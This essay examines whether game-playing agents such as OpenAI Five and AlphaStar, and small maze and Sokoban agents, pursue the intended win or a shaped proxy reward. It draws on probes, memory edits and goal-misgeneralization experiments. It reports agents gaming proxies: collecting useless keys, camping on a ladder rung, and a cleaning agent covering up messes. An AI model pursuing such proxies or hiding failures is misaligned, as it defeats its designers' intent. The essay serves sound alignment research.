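The team's division of gold is a slightly better test. The reward for a unit of gold is the same whichever hero gains it, but a match is easier to win when the gold goes to heroes that use it well. In June 2018, OpenAI Five gave unusually large amounts of early gold and experience to its supports. Later it concentrated resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. The shaped reward did not directly favor this change, so the change is some evidence that the agents were pursuing the win. The evidence is not strong, because strong heroes also go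 on to earn more gold and take more towers. The early preference for supports also made sense, because it made the team strong sooner and helped it win fast.

OpenAI Five also impressed observers by attacking with badly wounded heroes. Human players tend to be cautious when their health is low, whereas OpenAI Five seemed to judge well when an attack was worth the risk. Suppose each side's hero would yield 300 gold and 300 experience if killed. The attacker then gains a reward of 1.8 for a kill and the victim loses 1, which shifts the balance between the teams by 2.8. The attacker's own death shifts it back by the same amount. Leaving aside health and lost time, an agent pursuing these rewards with full team spirit should attack whenever it is more likely to kill than to die. A player who wants to win would often follow much the same rule. The two would differ when one death could decide the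 match, such as when the wounded hero is the only defender of the ancient.

OpenAI Five also used its slow-recharging abilities more readily than people do, who often save them for a better opportunity. This looks more like reward collection. An ability could bring some shaped reward now or a larger one in two minutes. At the final horizon of 840 seconds, discounting cuts the later reward by 13% and the time factor cuts the remainder by 10%, so the later reward has to be about 28% larger to justify waiting. At the initial horizon of 60 seconds, it would have to be about eight times larger. An agent that valued only the final victory would not discount the later opportunity in this way, because using the ability two minutes later need not delay the victory.

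OpenAI Five may use abilities more often than people do because people wait too long. An ability starts recharging once it is used and may be ready again for the next fight, so frequent use can win more games. The other possible explanation is the short horizon used early in training. A tester could distinguish the two by looking at positions just before a decisive battle, where saving the ability is clearly right. If OpenAI Five still used it on a passing enemy, the short horizon would be a plausible cause.

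Some odd moves have no aim behind them. The agent often placed wards, items that let a team see part of the map, in the direction the hero seemed to be walking. OpenAI suspected that this happened because a single output of the network determined both where to move and where to place a ward, and movement had taken up most of that output's capacity. The developers gave each decision its own output.

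Human teammates also saw motives in the agent's play. At the 2019 finals event, OpenAI showed that its agent could play in a mixed team with people, although it had trained only with copies of itself. The commentator Sheever, who played alongside it, said that one of its heroes "gave his life for me". That death doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing the win or the shaped reward, because at full team spirit both favour a death that helps the team more than it hurts it. The hero may equally have died because the agent misjudged a fight.

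### What remained human in AlphaStar

AlphaStar played its ladder games with the unconditional policy, so any resemblance to human play in those games had to come from what the network had learned during training.

AlphaStar had more freedom than a person in selecting units, and it could pick targets outside its camera view more accurately. Vinyals and colleagues write that it didn't seem to exploit either advantage, and they credit its training on human games. In support, they cite Dario Wünsch (TLO), a professional player who worked on the project. He found AlphaStar's control precise but not superhuman, and noticed that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once.

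His statement is good evidence that the games felt fair, but he doesn't discuss the cause. The limits on AlphaStar's actions would also have made extra control less useful. An earlier version seems to have been less restrained. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Wünsch said the play was "a little bit degenerate" before DeepMind tightened the limits. The agent often favoured a single type of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. Its play became more varied soon after the stricter limits came in.

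DeepMind found something similar in its smaller experiments, where agents allowed to act faster became weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have improved their fine control instead of learning varied strategies. So human habits did not always keep AlphaStar from using a mechanical advantage. This fits the KL penalty, which has the most influence when the human choice is nearly as good as the alternative. It also resembles OpenAI Five's early group fighting, in that an agent settled on a method that won games at the time and learned too little else.

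The main Protoss agents also changed their mix of units over the 44 days of training, as Vinyals and colleagues found by tracking the average number of each unit built. An agent that valued resembling people above all else would have had no reason to change its mix. But these counts come from games between agents, and an agent can change its units while keeping its openings, timing and many smaller habits.

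In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional player Diego Schwimer, known as Kelazhur, called the agent's play "unimaginably unusual" and its strategies entirely its own. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional known as MaNa, also thought the agent had developed its own strategies, though he could still spot weaknesses. DeepMind chose these comments for its announcement, and both players had advised the project. Still, the comments make it hard to believe that the finished agent was mainly copying people.

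DeepMind published the replays of all of AlphaStar's ladder games, so a more exact answer is possible. A researcher could compare the first 20 units and buildings in each game with the nearest human build order, using the edit distance from training. The version that had only imitated people also played on the ladder and would provide a baseline. The important cases would be human openings that the final agent kept even though its alternatives won more often.

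### The match that MaNa won

In December 2018, early AlphaStar agents won all ten of their games, five against Wünsch and five against Komincz. They played only Protoss on a single map, had no camera restriction, and could act more freely than later agents. AlphaStar's best-known defeat came in January 2019, when an early prototype with a camera lost a game to Komincz.

Komincz won that game by repeatedly flying a few units into AlphaStar's base and withdrawing them when its army came back to defend. This gave him time to build a winning force.

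DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar only for the result and for matching human strategies, not for defending buildings or chasing transports, so no reward could have made this response attractive for its own sake. Habit explains the behaviour well, since returning to defend is usually right and the agent apparently had no better response when the same raid came again. The behaviour also fits an agent that was pursuing the win but judged each raid separately. AlphaStar had few added rewards and still made mistakes of this kind, which is a reason to be careful about blaming OpenAI Five's mistakes on its many added rewards. Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun that even the later version of AlphaStar sometimes hit its own units with an area attack.

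### How Go programs behave when they are ahead

The board game Go shows much more clearly what an agent plays for. The player with more points wins, even if the margin is only half a point. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and then from wins and losses alone, often give away points when far ahead. Such a program chooses a move that wins 99% of the time by about one point over a move that wins 98% of the time by about 20 points.

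David Wu's program KataGo also takes the score into account. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two moves in the example are worth 0.98 and 0.96. An illustrative bonus of 0.002 per point would raise these values to about 0.98 and 1.00, making the second move the better choice. KataGo's actual score term is more complicated but has the same purpose, and the program keeps playing for points when the result is nearly certain.

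The two kinds of program play alike in close games but differently once they are clearly ahead. They are easy to compare in Go because both players can count the points, and because Go programs search through possible moves and compare their estimated values. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar searched this way, so an observer has to infer what they were pursuing from their moves alone.

By analogy with KataGo, an OpenAI Five that pursued its shaped reward should stop to destroy extra barracks even when the ancient is already exposed, because that reward increases with the margin of victory. AlphaStar's reward for the result does not depend on the margin and is not discounted, so an AlphaStar that pursued only the win could disregard everything else as much as AlphaGo did. Tidy, prompt finishes would not show that AlphaStar pursued more than the win, since it could have learned them from human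 games.

The published papers contain no comparable record for either agent. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five applied pressure effectively when it was well ahead, but a team applying pressure both takes barracks and advances on the ancient. They don't report how long exposed ancients stood or what the heroes did in the meantime. The first match against OG lasted 38 minutes, although the network's estimate of its chance of winning had reached 95% by about the 18th. The match's length doesn't show what either team did in the remaining 20 minutes.

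Replays could supply some of the missing figures. OpenAI released replays of the OG matches, and DeepMind's collection includes 90 ladder games by the final AlphaStar. But people usually concede once a match is lost, which is when this comparison would begin. A proper test would need human players who agree to play lost matches to the end.

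## What the networks' internal state predicted

Replays show what the heroes did, but not what information the network held at the time. To find out whether a hero attacking a tower had planned to destroy it, Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict later events from the agent's memory.

### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

The agent's memory is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 4,096 units for each hero. The units' values change at every decision as new observations come in. The agent's choice of action depends on these values, so a plan that lasts longer than a moment should leave some trace in them. A probe is a small model that predicts something from a network's internal values.

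OpenAI's probes predicted the team's probability of winning, the hero's final wealth rank, and whether the hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building. Wealth rank orders the team's five heroes by resources collected.

OpenAI needed examples labeled with the right answer to train a probe, but most of the 34-second training segments don't contain the match's result. Much as it did for the value function, OpenAI let estimates spread backwards from the end of the match. In the last segment, the label for win probability was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In every other segment, the label was the probe's own estimate at the end of that segment.

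For buildings, OpenAI also wanted to know whether the hero would help destroy one soon, so it discounted the prediction with a horizon of two minutes. If a hero is certain to help destroy a tower in 30 seconds, the correct reading is about 0.78. It falls to 0.61 for one minute and 0.08 for five. A reading of 0.61 could also mean a 78% chance of helping destroy the tower in 30 seconds, so these readings are not probabilities.

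Two hand-written programs used the predictions. One used the predicted wealth ranks to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team, such as wards, because human teams leave this to their poorest heroes. The other used win probability to choose heroes before a match. OpenAI estimated the win probability for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams from its pool of 17 heroes, and the program picked the hero that gave the highest probability if the opponents made their best picks in reply. In the first match against OG, the human team's first pick raised the estimate from 52.8% to 65.1%.

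During the draft, OpenAI's system chose heroes by the estimated chance of winning because OpenAI had written a program to do so. Once the match began, the policy network chose the actions, and nobody had designed it to use that estimate. Berner and colleagues describe outputs such as win probability as unnecessary for playing.

### Predictions in the match against OG

Berner and colleagues tracked the predictions through the first match against OG. Around the fifth minute, OG killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession, and the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped. Around the eighteenth minute, the agent's team killed three of OG's heroes, gathered in the middle lane and advanced, and the estimate reached 95%.

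Berner and colleagues also replayed the match through successive versions of Rerun. Version 5,000, from early in training, already gave rough estimates of which situations lead to a win. Later versions' estimates grew closer to the original agent's, although the two agents had learned from separate games. The estimates therefore probably reflect something real about the match instead of a quirk of one network. But Berner and colleagues also point out that inexperienced spectators can judge who is ahead by simple rules of thumb. A probe could likewise predict the winner fairly well from the teams' surviving heroes and buildings, which are among the network's inputs.

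The shaped reward moved in the same direction as the win probability at both moments. Three deaths in the fifth minute lowered the team's reward by about 2.3, not counting the gold and experience that OG gained.

The building predictions more closely resemble a plan. In one example, two of the agent's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked an outer tower in the bottom lane, and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose. Human players' heroes then chased them away, and the prediction fell to zero. Half a minute later, the agent's creeps destroyed the tower without the two heroes' help.

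In the other example, all five of the agent's heroes attacked the second tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few of the human players' heroes came to save it. Most of the agent's heroes turned and chased them a fair distance from the tower, and the predictions for those agent heroes dropped.

The probes predicted whether a hero would take part in attacking a tower, but the whole team gets the reward for it. When the creeps finished off the first tower, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden received the same reward as if they had stayed. The heroes that left the second tower also lost little, because it was about to fall and the chase could bring kills. A player who cared only about winning might well have chased the defenders too, since they can't protect the next tower if they're dead. Both examples show that the predictions changed with the situation, but neither helps identify what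 the heroes were pursuing.

### Attacks predicted up to 90 seconds ahead

Three of the agent's developers examined such predictions more systematically. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained probes for team and enemy attacks on buildings, kills, deaths, future gold and the places on the map that a hero would reach. For an event such as the fall of a tower, they calculated the label backwards through time:

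yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, so the label is 1 when the tower falls and gets smaller the earlier the decision. They set γ to 1 − 1/900, which gives the same two-minute horizon. For rewards that add up, such as gold, they used a discounted sum instead of the maximum.

The researchers tested the predictions about buildings on 1,000 self-play games, after using another 4,000 games to set the threshold for counting a reading as a prediction. They measured recall, the share of real events that the probe predicted, and the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. Predictions of the agent's own attacks were best at about version 10,000. Predictions of enemy attacks kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000. The first correct prediction tended to come earlier with more training.

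The paper's abstract describes evidence of planning "minutes before" the agent carries out its subgoals, but its conclusion gives a range of 30 to 90 seconds. The examples from the OG matches fit the shorter estimate. In the first match, the probes predicted an attack on the middle towers, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the probes also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second match, the team approached a predicted target after 27 seconds, and the probes now also predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend that tower 36 seconds later, the prediction disappeared.

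The method wasn't well suited to finding longer plans. With a two-minute horizon, an attack that is certain to succeed in five minutes has a label of only 0.08, which is hard to tell apart from no attack. The 90-second range may therefore reflect the limits of the probes more than how far ahead the agent plans.

It is also unclear how much planning the shorter predictions reveal. If five heroes are walking down the middle lane together, a spectator can predict an attack on the middle tower without knowing their plans. Raiman and colleagues used probes with several layers, which can compute part of such a prediction themselves. Training the same probes on the raw observations would have shown how much worse they did without the network's internal state, but neither paper reports this check. The comparison between versions partly makes up for this, since the later networks held more useful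 information than the early ones.

Better play did not always come with more predictable attacks. Rerun's TrueSkill rating rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000, a large gain in strength, but the accuracy of predictions of its own attacks had already peaked. Perhaps its opponents, which were mostly copies of itself, had become better at disrupting attacks. The prediction scores are a poor measure of how far ahead the agent planned.

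### Information that the agent may not have used

OpenAI stopped the building and wealth probes from changing the agent during training, but for what Berner and colleagues call historical reasons, it let the win-probability probe pass a very small training signal into the memory and the rest of the agent. This also complicates the evidence about winning, because training directly encouraged the memory, if only slightly, to hold information that helps predict the result. The influence may have lasted for most of the main training run, since a network diagram from August 2018, soon after the run began, already included a win-probability output (OpenAI, 2018).

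The network also used the same memory to calculate its value function, an estimate of shaped reward. Training put much more weight on this estimate than on win probability. Information about winning in the memory is therefore no better evidence for the first hypothesis than information about shaped reward is for the second. The agent may have used one, both or neither to choose its actions.

The building predictions can't show which of the three hypotheses is correct either, because the agent would attack towers under all of them, and a probe could predict those attacks from the agent's memory.

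AlphaStar offers even less evidence of this kind. Its value function for the match result is the obvious counterpart to OpenAI Five's win probability, but Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar's value network also received information about the opponent that the policy did not. An accurate estimate from that network therefore does not show what information the policy had.

### Changing a plan inside a smaller agent

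Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Several teams have done this with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board.

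The researchers then built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one that also worked. They edited the memory so that the probes would read the short route as "never used" and the first step of the long route as planned. With these edits in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the puzzle in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. When the choice was between routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The predicted routes changed along with the behaviour, so the agent seems to have followed an altered plan rather than taken another path by chance.

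In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made similar edits on harder, standard puzzles. They found that a probe's accuracy did not always predict whether editing what it read would change the agent's actions.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score, out of 100 | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
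| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Editing the information that the next-box probe detected rarely changed what the agent did, even though the F1 scores suggest that this probe is almost as informative as the one for box movements. The accuracy of OpenAI's predictions about towers likewise doesn't show whether editing the information behind them would change behavior.

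But an edit can fail even when the agent uses the information. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same kind of network without probes. They found sets of internal values, which they called path channels, that directly represent future moves. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the earlier probe under the same generous scoring. The earlier probe had given weight to values that merely tended to accompany the plan.

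The researchers could then trace how the network builds a plan. It extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, removes routes that run into obstacles, and lets the strongest remaining route suppress the others. When the researchers removed the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels, the share of puzzles solved fell by 41.3%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5%.

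Like OpenAI Five, the Sokoban agent was trained with a reward that had several parts: 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off, and −0.1 for every step. The penalty for steps favours short routes, and the agent usually takes them, but the values in its path channels do not reflect a route's length. The agent chooses short routes because they connect a box with a target sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it choose the longer of two routes.

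The network's value function, by contrast, probably accounts for route length. Taufeeque and colleagues think it may count the squares on the planned routes. If they are right, the network estimates future reward, including the penalty for steps, but chooses its route in another way. OpenAI Five's value function could similarly estimate shaped reward well without the policy using that estimate to choose between a tower and the ancient.

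The Sokoban edits changed the agent's plans but not its aim. In the 2024 experiments, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped editing. This suggests that the agent was still working towards a solution, but the edits don't show whether it valued solving the puzzle or placing each box. An edit that made OpenAI Five attack a different tower would have the same limitation. In a small maze-solving network, researchers have moved the goal itself.

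### A comparable experiment for OpenAI Five

To tell whether an agent pursues the win or the shaped reward, a tester would need positions in which the two favour different actions. For example, an agent might be able to destroy an exposed ancient immediately or take a barracks first. An agent pursuing shaped reward would take the barracks even at a 5% risk of losing the match. The tester could find such positions by saving states from self-play games and playing out both options many times. The agent's choice would be informative, but habit could lead to either option.

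The next step would be to change the memory's estimate of one quantity while keeping the other fixed. Let v be the change in the memory that most efficiently raises the value function's output, and let w be the change that most efficiently raises the output of a simple linear probe for winning. These changes overlap because good positions usually have both a high chance of winning and a high shaped return. The tester can remove the overlap:

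w′ = w − [(w · v)/(v · v)]v

Moving the memory along w′ raises the estimated chance of winning. It doesn't change the value function's output at all, because OpenAI Five's value function is linear in its memory.

The agent's willingness to gamble would be a good behaviour to watch. Suppose a fight is equally likely to gain or lose a team 3,000 gold relative to its opponents. An agent that cared only about the reward for gold would be indifferent to the fight, whether ahead or behind. An agent that wanted to win should usually accept the fight when far behind and avoid it when far ahead. If lowering the network's estimate of its chance of winning made the heroes accept more of these fights, while its estimate of shaped reward stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the agent pursues the win.

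The tester would need to edit the memories of all five heroes, because each has its own. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the effect came from merely disturbing the network. A learned habit of playing safely when ahead could also depend on the estimated chance of winning, so the tester would also look for the same pattern in other decisions, such as whether to save an ability or defend a building. If nothing changed, the agent might not use the estimate, or the probe might have picked out the wrong values, as the early Sokoban probe partly did.

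This experiment requires the trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues released theirs in 2024, and the 2025 study used it. OpenAI does not appear to have released OpenAI Five's weights, and Berner and colleagues offer only replays and other supplementary material for download. DeepMind published replays and pseudocode for AlphaStar, but it is unclear whether the final agents' weights are available. Replays of either agent are not enough for this experiment because they contain its moves but not its memory.

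## Small agents in which the goal and the proxy were pulled apart

Researchers can run all of such an experiment in small games, because they train the agents themselves and decide what every level contains. Several groups have used these games to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) published what they describe as the first demonstrations. They trained their agents with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five.

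### Training where the goal and the proxy coincide

The researchers choose a game in which the goal and a proxy call for the same behaviour, and train an agent until it plays well. Then they change the levels so that the two call for different behaviour, and see which one the agent pursues. They also check that it still plays skilfully.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

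Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide that the agent is ignoring it, because such an agent often reaches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent jumped up and down indefinitely with the coin to its left.

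Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Neither choice is wrong, because the agent could not have learned from the training levels whether colour or shape mattered.

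The reward was correct in all of these games, but the agents still learned to pursue something else. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to pick up a proxy when it is easier to learn than the goal or comes up more often. Gold in Dota 2 meets both conditions, because it is a single number in the network's inputs and changes every few seconds, whereas the ancient is destroyed only once, at the end of the game. An agent might therefore learn to pursue gold even if it were rewarded only for winning.

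### Lost skill and wrong descriptions

An agent that does badly in an unfamiliar position may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not know what to do there. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has learned to walk from a fixed starting square to a fixed goal. If they move the goal and the agent walks efficiently to the old location, it has kept its skill but is heading for the wrong place. If they move the start and the agent gets stuck, it had only memorized a route.

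Human teams at The International trapped OpenAI Five's heroes in places they could not get out of, which looks like the case of the memorized route. If the heroes instead farmed beside an exposed ancient, this could count as a different goal only if they still farmed and fought as well as usual. Even then, the network might not have detected that the ancient was exposed, just as the CoinRun agent might not have recognized a coin in an unusual place. Removing the nearby creeps would help to settle this. If the heroes then destroyed the ancient at once, they had been able to recognize the opportunity while they were farming.

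Observers can also easily misdescribe what the agent pursues. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. In all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it walked through and kept going, so "move right" is the better description.

The agent's value function, however, gave its highest estimates when the character stood just in front of the wall. The researchers checked these estimates on 950 images and found that whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So one training run produced a policy and a value function that did not match, and neither tracked the coin. Like the Sokoban results, this suggests that OpenAI Five's value function may be a poor guide to what its policy pursued.

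### Keys that open nothing

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one to open each chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The detour delayed the last reward, which lowered the agent's discounted return.

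In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later built a version with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. An agent can open at most 3 chests in either. With 3 keys, each key opens another chest, and a chest is rarely far away, so an agent that treats collecting keys as the goal loses almost nothing. With 10 keys, 7 are useless because there are only 3 chests to open.

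This experiment is the closest of these to OpenAI Five gathering gold. Gold helps a team win only through what it buys, and at some point the team has enough. When the opponents are trapped in their base and their ancient is exposed, another 1,000 gold for each hero doesn't make victory more likely. An agent that kept farming at that point would show retained proxy behaviour, like the agent that collects seven useless keys.

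The key-collecting agent is an imperfect match for OpenAI Five. Keys were scarce in every training maze, so the agent never had a chance to learn when to stop collecting them. OpenAI Five regularly had surplus gold, because one side is far ahead near the end of many matches and because OpenAI randomized the heroes' starting gold. The key-collecting agent also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. That looks more like misreading the picture than strongly valuing keys. OpenAI Five could not have made that mistake, because it received lists of numbers instead of pictures.

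### Two destinations in one maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents with the cheese placed randomly within a corner region, and varied the region's size between agents. Agents trained with larger regions found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project that Turner supervised. In training, that network's cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

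The researchers ran the network in about 5,000 new mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In most of the others it headed for the corner, though in some it reached neither.

They then tried to predict the choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese by walking. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than its walking distance alone would predict.

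Mini and colleagues looked inside the network for the source of this behaviour. About halfway through its calculations, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out roughly like the maze. By eye, the researchers found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

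The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network to a high value. The agent then often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

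The agent's tendency to head for the corner was partly separate from its tendency to head for the cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's internal values changed when they removed the cheese from a maze, then subtracted that difference in other runs. The agent made fewer moves towards the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it head for the corner more. Making both changes at once produced both effects, without either interfering with the other. Adding the cheese difference or subtracting the corner difference did not have the opposite effect, which suggests that the researchers had not found a simple way to turn each goal up or down.

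Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails, so there is no single answer to whether the agent wants the cheese or the corner. This conclusion falls between the hypothesis that the agent has a single aim and the hypothesis that it is a bundle of habits. A habit such as "turn right at a fork" can't explain why changing one number sends the agent to a particular place in a maze it has never seen. But the agent has more trouble reaching places far from its usual route than it should if it had a general ability to go wherever it aims.

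OpenAI Five could be a similar mixture, going for the ancient in some positions and for barracks in others. If so, its choice in a single test position would be misleading, however clear it was. The maze researchers needed thousands of forks to see the pattern. Their network also had channels laid out like the maze, so they could see where it represented the cheese by looking at those channels. OpenAI Five's memory has no such layout, so finding where it represents the ancient would require probes.

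### How many levels must separate the two

A small change to the training levels is often enough to prevent the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often at test time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, so it evidently did not need to see every coin position during training.

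However, the separating levels help only if failing them lowers the agent's average reward enough to matter. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner earns 1 − α on average. If α is 1%, it earns 0.99, and training that ends within 0.02 of the best possible result may well leave such an agent unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, an agent that fully pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal.

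In these experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be separating levels in the corner maze and in keys and chests. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually appeared with the cheese, 1% was enough. Because the share depends on the game, we can't infer from these figures how many such positions OpenAI Five would have needed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best return an agent could have earned in a level and the return it did earn. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of about 1 when it is not. A second process searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often, so the agent keeps getting mazes with the cheese elsewhere as long as it ignores the cheese. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the lowest possible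 worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return in any mix of levels from the same game, so it can't be pursuing a proxy that lowers its return by more than ε.

In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the levels in the original mix separated the goal from the proxy, a share at which ordinary training failed. The most capable version also made small random changes to difficult levels and was given the exact best possible return for every level. It worked in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

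The best possible return is usually impossible to calculate outside such small games, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the agent's best result so far in each level. This estimate was poor in keys and chests, because an agent that rarely opens all the chests in a maze full of keys makes the maze look less rewarding than it is. The method then missed the mazes it was supposed to find, and one version did worse than ordinary training.

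Self-play and AlphaStar's league put some of the same pressure on agents without calculating regret, because opponents can learn to exploit an agent that wastes effort on a proxy. A fixed maze doesn't respond to the agent's mistakes. Agents trained in either system should therefore be less likely than agents trained in mazes to pursue a proxy at the expense of the goal.

Self-play protects against this only partly. An opponent that shares the agent's habits may never discover how to punish them, and OpenAI Five remained weak against teams that split up and avoided fights. Opponents trapped in their base can't punish anything, so heroes that stop to destroy a barracks there lose just a few seconds, much as the key-collecting agent does. Self-play is therefore least reassuring in won positions, where this kind of behaviour would be easiest to recognize.

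A search for regret would not necessarily have helped OpenAI either. The method works for an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in levels where the goal and the proxy differ. With OpenAI's shaped reward, the highest-scoring choice at minute 30 is to take the barracks before the ancient, even at a 5% risk of losing the match. An agent that did so would have no regret measured in shaped reward, so the search would pass over the position, even though the agent would have a regret of five percentage points measured in wins.

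### Proxies that earned reward themselves

In all of these experiments, the proxy earned no reward. OpenAI Five, by contrast, received reward directly for gold, thousands of times more often than for winning, so gold should have been easier to learn as a target than the keys were. The difference also changes how to interpret a failure, because an agent that pursues gold while gold earns reward is doing what training rewarded.

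Agents can pursue rewarded proxies at the expense of the goal. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 agent trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The character has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The function also rewarded reaching the top rung, because that usually comes before success. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

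*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two agents. The first, trained only on a shaped proxy for cleaning, scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the real task. It made no deliveries and twice used an action that covers up a mess. The second, trained with a constraint against this, also scored 23 on the proxy but 2 on the real task. Someone who saw only the proxy scores could not tell the two agents apart. OpenAI may have been in that position with the accidental edit that made its agent win more often.

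These agents were still earning reward for the proxy, so they can't show whether an agent keeps pursuing a proxy after the reward stops. In one experiment in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent was rewarded the first time it picked up a piece of metal but not for picking it up again. It picked up the metal, then repeatedly dropped it and picked it up until its 100 steps ran out, and never completed the task. Another agent, with a similar one-time reward, picked up an axe and then did nothing useful.

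This resembles farming for gold that no longer matters, and here the proxy did earn reward. But the evidence is only a few example runs. The behavior may have arisen because training strengthened picking up metal in general, or because the agent had no way to tell whether it had already collected its reward. OpenAI Five's network could not observe its reward either, though its memory could at least hold a record of what the heroes had done.

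A suitable experiment for OpenAI Five would reward an agent for a proxy at first and later stop. Brown and Young (2026) come closer to this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes that each contained an object of a particular colour and shape. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. After three million steps, they replaced the object with a different one and trained the agents for another three million. Then they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

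An agent trained first to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The same pattern appeared across the 96 agents trained in two stages. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three-quarters of an agent's comparisons, and the scores predicted the agent's preferred object in about 90% of the rest.

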